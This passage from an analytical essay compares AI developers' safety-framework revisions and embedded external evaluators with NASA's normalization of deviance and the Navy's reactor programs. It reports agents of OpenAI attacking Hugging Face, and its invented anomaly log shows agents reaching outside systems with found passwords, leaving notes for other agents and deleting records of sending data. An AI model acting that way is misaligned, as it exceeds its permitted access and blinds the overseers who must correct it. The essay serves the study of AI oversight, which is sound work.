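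The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and make sure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues propose a test for whether companies that revise their safety rules are learning or normalizing deviance. If they are learning, the revisions should follow new information about safety. Normalization should instead produce revisions that follow competitive events, and over time it should make the rules more permissive and give competitors a more established place in them.

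OpenAI's changes of August 2026 fit the learning prediction, because the company tightened its rules after an attack by its own agents and after evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The clause about competitors and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment fit the other prediction better, since both companies referred to competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The remaining changes did not clearly follow either type of event.

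The test is hard to apply because AI companies release models and publish safety findings so often that almost any revision comes soon after both. For example, OpenAI updated its framework just before releasing its o3 model, but it also said that it had learned from a year of research and deployment. Researchers would need to decide in advance which events count and how soon a revision must follow, or they could find an event to support either explanation.

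Anthropic's three most questionable changes also each relaxed a rule around the time it became difficult to follow. The company extended the evaluation interval after missing a deadline, narrowed the security standard when it first had to apply it, and dropped the pause commitment before reaching the levels where it expected trouble. This timing looks bad, but a company is also most likely to discover that a rule is badly written when the rule becomes difficult to follow.

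A bigger problem is that competition is different from normalization. In Vaughan's account, people come to believe that a risk is acceptable. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic still thought the industry needed strong safeguards, and it promised to publish the gaps between its own measures and those it recommended. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar argument from OpenAI, that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to others. People who argue this way see a danger and continue for strategic reasons, as NASA's administrator did when he approved the 2006 shuttle launch over his safety chief's objections. Barkett's test would count such decisions as normalization, but they need a different remedy because the people making them already know about the risk.

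The clearest sign of normalization at NASA was a change in reviewers' reasons for accepting O-ring damage. By late 1985, they were accepting it because it was "within experience base". The AI companies' published justifications contain little of this reasoning. Anthropic said its 2024 shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it did not argue that its models were safe because earlier ones had caused no disaster.

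That is only weak reassurance, because NASA's drift did not show up in its formal standards either. Investigators found it in waivers, meeting slides and the way staff closed anomalies. The equivalents at an AI company would be its decisions about alerts and failed tests, which it rarely publishes. A company that can rewrite its own rules may also need fewer waivers, so a reader would have to compare the rules with older versions to notice what had changed.

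The Astra case is a more direct test of whether a written threshold affects decisions. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, and it slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required this slowdown. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The booster project, by contrast, had waived its launch constraint for six flights in a row. OpenAI followed its rule even though doing so delayed its work, which counts against the view that such frameworks have no effect.

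It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused, because the Hugging Face attack had become public less than three weeks earlier. The rule also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, the company was still running some Astra training under new security requirements, while much of the other work remained paused. OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and released Astra two days later. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when its new safeguards became adequate, which the company itself decided.

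## Would a single AGI developer treat anomalies as NASA did?

No single developer of artificial general intelligence exists, so any claim about how one would treat anomalies is an inference from organizations that resemble it in some respects. NASA is one of the better guides because it normalized two fatal faults while it had no domestic rival in crewed launch.

### Pressure without rivals

NASA had a foreign rival for part of this time, the Soviet Union, which flew its own crews. The race against it had shaped the agency, so rivalry may have played some part in the Challenger launch. Columbia is the closer comparison to a single developer, because NASA made most of its decisions to accept foam loss after the Cold War, and by 2003 Russia was its partner on the space station.

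The pressure on NASA came from its budget, its schedule, and its commitments to partners. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over about a decade, and that NASA had repeatedly taken money from it to cover the International Space Station's cost overruns. NASA's leaders had also staked their credibility on the launch date for Node 2, a station module. Only the shuttle could carry the remaining modules, including European and Japanese ones that were ready to fly, so a long delay also held up NASA's partners.

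Having no rival put pressure on NASA. The Challenger commission wrote that the nation's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate." A single AGI developer could face the same pressure. If hospitals, companies and government offices all run on its models and can't switch to another supplier, they will all complain whenever it takes a model offline. The comparison is weaker for training, because a developer can stop training a new model and keep selling the old one, while NASA had no older shuttle to fly during a pause.

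NASA also had time to correct itself. In 1999, after several close calls, it set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, which concluded that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. That is close to a definition of normalized deviance. No competitor stood to gain if NASA slowed down to address the problem. Still, at the STS-113 readiness review three years later, NASA accepted a rationale for foam loss that relied on past success.

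### Vaughan's three factors without competitors

The shared belief that a risk is acceptable would most easily carry over to a single developer. It can form without competition, since it grows out of an organization's own harmless anomalies, and participants in the near-miss experiments had no rivals. But a rival's failures can weaken the belief, and a single developer would have only its own failures as warnings. For example, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said for the first time that their own models had hacked real systems.

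The culture of production depends more on competition, at least in AI. Without rival companies or countries, much of the pressure should ease, but perhaps not quickly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced NASA's "can-do" culture to the race to the Moon and found that it had lasted beyond the Cold War. Apollo's success had also left employees seeing NASA as a "perfect place", which made it hard for them to recognize its faults. A developer that ends up alone will probably have outpaced its rivals under managers it promoted for speed, and those managers will still be in charge once the rivals are gone.

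New pressures could also replace the old ones. A lone company would have investors expecting a return on its monopoly, and a state project would answer to officials who had promised results. NASA's history is more relevant to the state project. Barkett and colleagues suggest studying whether safety commitments erode differently under governments than in markets. Without such a study, NASA is a weak basis for predicting how a private monopoly would behave.

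Structural secrecy comes from division of labor and hierarchy, so a single AGI developer would still have it. Security rules could make it worse by dividing the staff further, as they did when Columbia's managers lacked the clearance to judge what the military's images could show.

A lone developer might be more open with outsiders, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company with no close competitors would have less reason to withhold such information, unless it feared creating a rival.

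### Why a lone developer might do better

A lone developer could stop work without losing its lead. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years after each accident and was still the only American organization launching crews each time it resumed. But NASA did lose work after Challenger, when President Reagan took it out of the business of launching private satellites and the military stopped relying on the shuttle for its own payloads. A White House advisory committee later put the cost of recovering from the accident at $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter.

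AI companies can slow down even when they have rivals. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. A lone developer would find this easier. It could not say, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment, that safeguards would put it at too great a disadvantage unless others adopted them too.

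A single developer could also take more time to look for causes. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed testing about two days after it found the compromised server. Investigating for two months would have given competitors a chance to get ahead. A developer without competitors would mainly lose money during such a pause and delay any good its next model might do.

However, both of NASA's long halts followed deaths. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also counted three occasions when technical problems grounded the shuttle fleet for a month or more, so NASA was willing to stop for faults it took seriously, but it didn't take the O-rings or the foam seriously enough. The freedom to stop helps only if somebody thinks an anomaly is worth stopping for, and normalization makes people less likely to think so.

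### Why it might do worse

A lone developer would have no rivals to learn from. Cotra says AI companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Researchers read other companies' risk reports to see how they approach problems such as monitoring. She adds that these reports often lack the detail that would make them really useful, so a lone developer would lose less by not having them.

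Rivals can also test each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes OpenAI and Anthropic doing this. Anthropic said no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. A lone developer could have two of its own teams test each other's models, but both would have the same bosses and schedule.

Outside experts would probably become scarcer. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so expertise is concentrated among the builders. If only one organization builds these systems, almost everyone with recent experience will work there or will have left under its confidentiality terms. An engineer who resigns over a safety concern will have no comparable employer to go to, which makes objecting riskier. In a state project, official secrecy could prevent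 even former staff from explaining their concerns.

A developer might also be unable to learn from its first disaster. After NASA's accidents, investigators could work out what had gone wrong from the wreckage and records. Barkett and colleagues warn that the consequences of a large enough AI failure may be "neither recoverable nor legible enough to serve as a corrective." This applies to any developer of very powerful AI. If there are several, though, a weaker one may fail first and warn the others, while a lone developer would be the first to run into each new kind of failure.

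### The Navy's submarines and reactors

The US Navy is the best evidence that an organization can run dangerous technology for decades without following NASA's pattern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the shuttle program with two Navy programs:

- **Naval Reactors**, which the Navy runs jointly with the Department of Energy, handles the nuclear reactors on American warships from design to disposal. By 2003 it had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident.
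- **SUBSAFE** is meant to prevent submarines from flooding. The Navy started it in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank.

The calculation for safe shuttle flights also applies to the reactors. If all reactor-years are alike, 5,500 of them without an accident give a 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate of about one in 1,800 reactor-years. This is much better evidence of safety than 87 safe shuttle flights.

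SUBSAFE had a less perfect beginning, as the Navy lost another nuclear submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968. But from the start, the Navy sensibly limited how deep a submarine could dive and how it could maneuver until independent inspectors had recertified it. The temperature limit that Thiokol's engineers had wanted for the shuttle was similar.

The Navy stayed strict even though it had a powerful foreign rival until the end of the Cold War, whereas NASA no longer faced that kind of competition by the time of Columbia. This suggests that who controls the safety standards matters more than whether there are rivals.

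The Columbia Accident Investigation Board emphasized this control most. In both Navy programs, the people who control the technical requirements have separate funding and do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A submarine program manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the technical authority and another organization that checks compliance. The Navy grants few exceptions, whereas the shuttle program controlled its own requirements and often waived them.

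Some of the Navy's other practices work against specific steps in normalization. Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax a limit can find out what it was for. Its director serves for at least eight years, which is long enough to notice a slow change in standards. It also relies on formal written reports, where problems are easier to see than on slides. When nobody disagrees with a recommendation, its managers have to examine it critically themselves. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers took silence as agreement.

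The Navy even made better use of the Challenger accident than NASA did. Starting in 1996, Naval Reactors taught the lessons of the accident to more than 5,000 of its people. NASA did not use any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers, although some of its senior managers attended the Navy's 143rd seminar on Challenger.

The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these rockets and 14.6 percent for commercial ones, but the two groups may have differed in more than their inspections.

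This evidence has the opposite selection problem from Vaughan's, because the board chose these organizations for their success. The board did not look for others that had an independent technical authority and suffered disasters anyway.

A lone developer could adopt several of the Navy's practices. It could give a separate technical authority its own budget and the final say over every exception to a safety limit. If an agent broke out of its test environment, the authority could restrict it to computers with no network connection until someone outside the project cleared it. Recording the reasons for limits and requiring critical review when nobody objects would take little effort.

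The Navy's way of assessing submarine safety would be harder to copy. Its engineers check whether a submarine meets fixed requirements rather than estimating the odds of failure. A developer can check a model against a rule barring internet access, but not easily against a goal such as honesty. Naval Reactors also had decades to refine its requirements, while AI models change every few months.

Independence would be the hardest part. Naval Reactors belongs to two government departments, so no submarine program manager can close it. A company's leaders could overrule or abolish a technical authority they had created, unless a law or an outside body prevented them. A government could protect such an authority in a state project, but NASA's safety office stayed weak even though NASA was a government agency.

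In 2002 a task force supported by RAND suggested a simpler arrangement for the shuttle, in which NASA, its contractor and an independent safety office would each hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch. The safety office could stop any launch by refusing to turn its key. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations, or intervene during a flight if an anomaly occurred.

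### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six members workspace and company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could block publication entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under those terms, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

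OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access after Anthropic did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four organizations but argues that they fall short of this promise. Transluce also states, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, though with agreed limits on access.

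| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose whether they affected its findings |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
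| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Its own report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

None of these arrangements appears to give the evaluators the power to stop a release. They can influence the companies by publishing, or by reporting to people who do have that power. Transluce, for instance, will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

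Access during development is an improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. But most of that attack came from an internal research model, and under its agreement, Transluce could not publish results about such a model.

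Another restriction limits what outsiders can learn about employees' beliefs. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Vaughan relied heavily on evidence of what employees believed. Under rules like these, an evaluator might see that staff had let a test continue but be unable to publish their reasons.

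The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced a useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but suggested that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was comparing the models with a threshold Anthropic had set in advance, which is how an outsider can counter a moving baseline.

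Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the answer is no, because METR has too few people (about 35 in total), some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and it accepts free use of those companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank can't ask them to leave.

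METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

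Even full cooperation would leave some doubt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible when the paper was written. The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would help counter normalization, because a developer could not keep using an old approval to justify a new model.

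A lone developer would probably face weaker evaluators. Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, so competition helped bring about these arrangements. METR has also assessed agents at four companies in one exercise. Evaluators of a single developer would have nothing to compare it with and, if they lost its goodwill, no other company at the same level to study.

### Signs of normalization in an anomaly log

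Suppose a developer forbids its agents to contact any system outside their test environment. The table shows an invented log of one year's violations, none of which caused serious harm. The fixed limit is zero outside systems, as in the original rule. The moving limit is the largest number of outside systems that any agent has contacted so far.

| Month | What the agent did | Outside systems reached | Above the fixed limit of 0? | Moving limit before the event | Above the moving limit? |
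|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Downloaded a public file | 1 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| March | Opened a website that staff had put on the allowed list by mistake | 1 | Yes | 1 | No |
| April | Logged in to servers with a password it had found | 4 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| June | Left notes for other agents on a public forum | 1 | Yes | 4 | No |
| August | Logged in to servers with another password it had found | 3 | Yes | 4 | No |
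| October | Sent data to a server and deleted the record of doing so | 1 | Yes | 4 | No |
| December | Logged in to servers with a third password | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |

All seven events broke the original rule, but only two exceeded the moving limit, and neither came after April. By that limit, the second half of the year would seem to have gone well. Yet the October event may be the most serious on the list, because an agent that deletes records makes every later entry less reliable. The number of outside systems involved doesn't reflect that danger, much as the depth of O-ring erosion didn't reflect the danger in January 1985.

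The reasons staff write down when they close each case show more about whether they have normalized violations than the number of violations or a decision to carry on, neither of which proves it. The next table gives two possible closing notes for the same event.

| Event | Note that suggests normalization | Note that suggests sound judgment |
|---|---|---|
| March | "Harmless, like January. Closed." | "We corrected the list and repeated the task 300 times with no violation. Closed." |
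| August | "Fewer servers than in April. Continue." | "We predicted that April's fix would prevent this. It didn't. April reopened, runs stopped." |
| October | "Only one server. Minor." | "First deleted record. Check whether earlier logs are complete before running more tests." |
| December | "Agents often do this. Raise the limit to 4." | "Limit stays at 0. Any exception needs approval from outside the project." |

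Both March notes close the case, but only one gives a tested explanation. The calculation used for shuttle flights puts the violation rate below 1 percent after 300 runs without a violation. NASA could never have launched that many shuttles, but an AI developer can do that many runs, so it has less excuse for relying on the last run having gone well.

In some of the August notes, but not others, staff had said beforehand what their repair should achieve. If they had, a repeat of the problem is evidence against their explanation. Otherwise, they can treat each repeat as a separate problem, as the booster engineers did.

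An evaluator inside the company could read a random sample of closed anomaly cases and count how many were closed because staff had tested the cause and how many because the anomaly resembled an earlier one. The evaluator could also check whether work ever stopped for an anomaly that had harmed nobody and that no outsider knew about. Staff who know what evaluators look for can learn to write more convincing notes, so the evaluator should check computer records to see whether runs stopped on the dates recorded in the notes.
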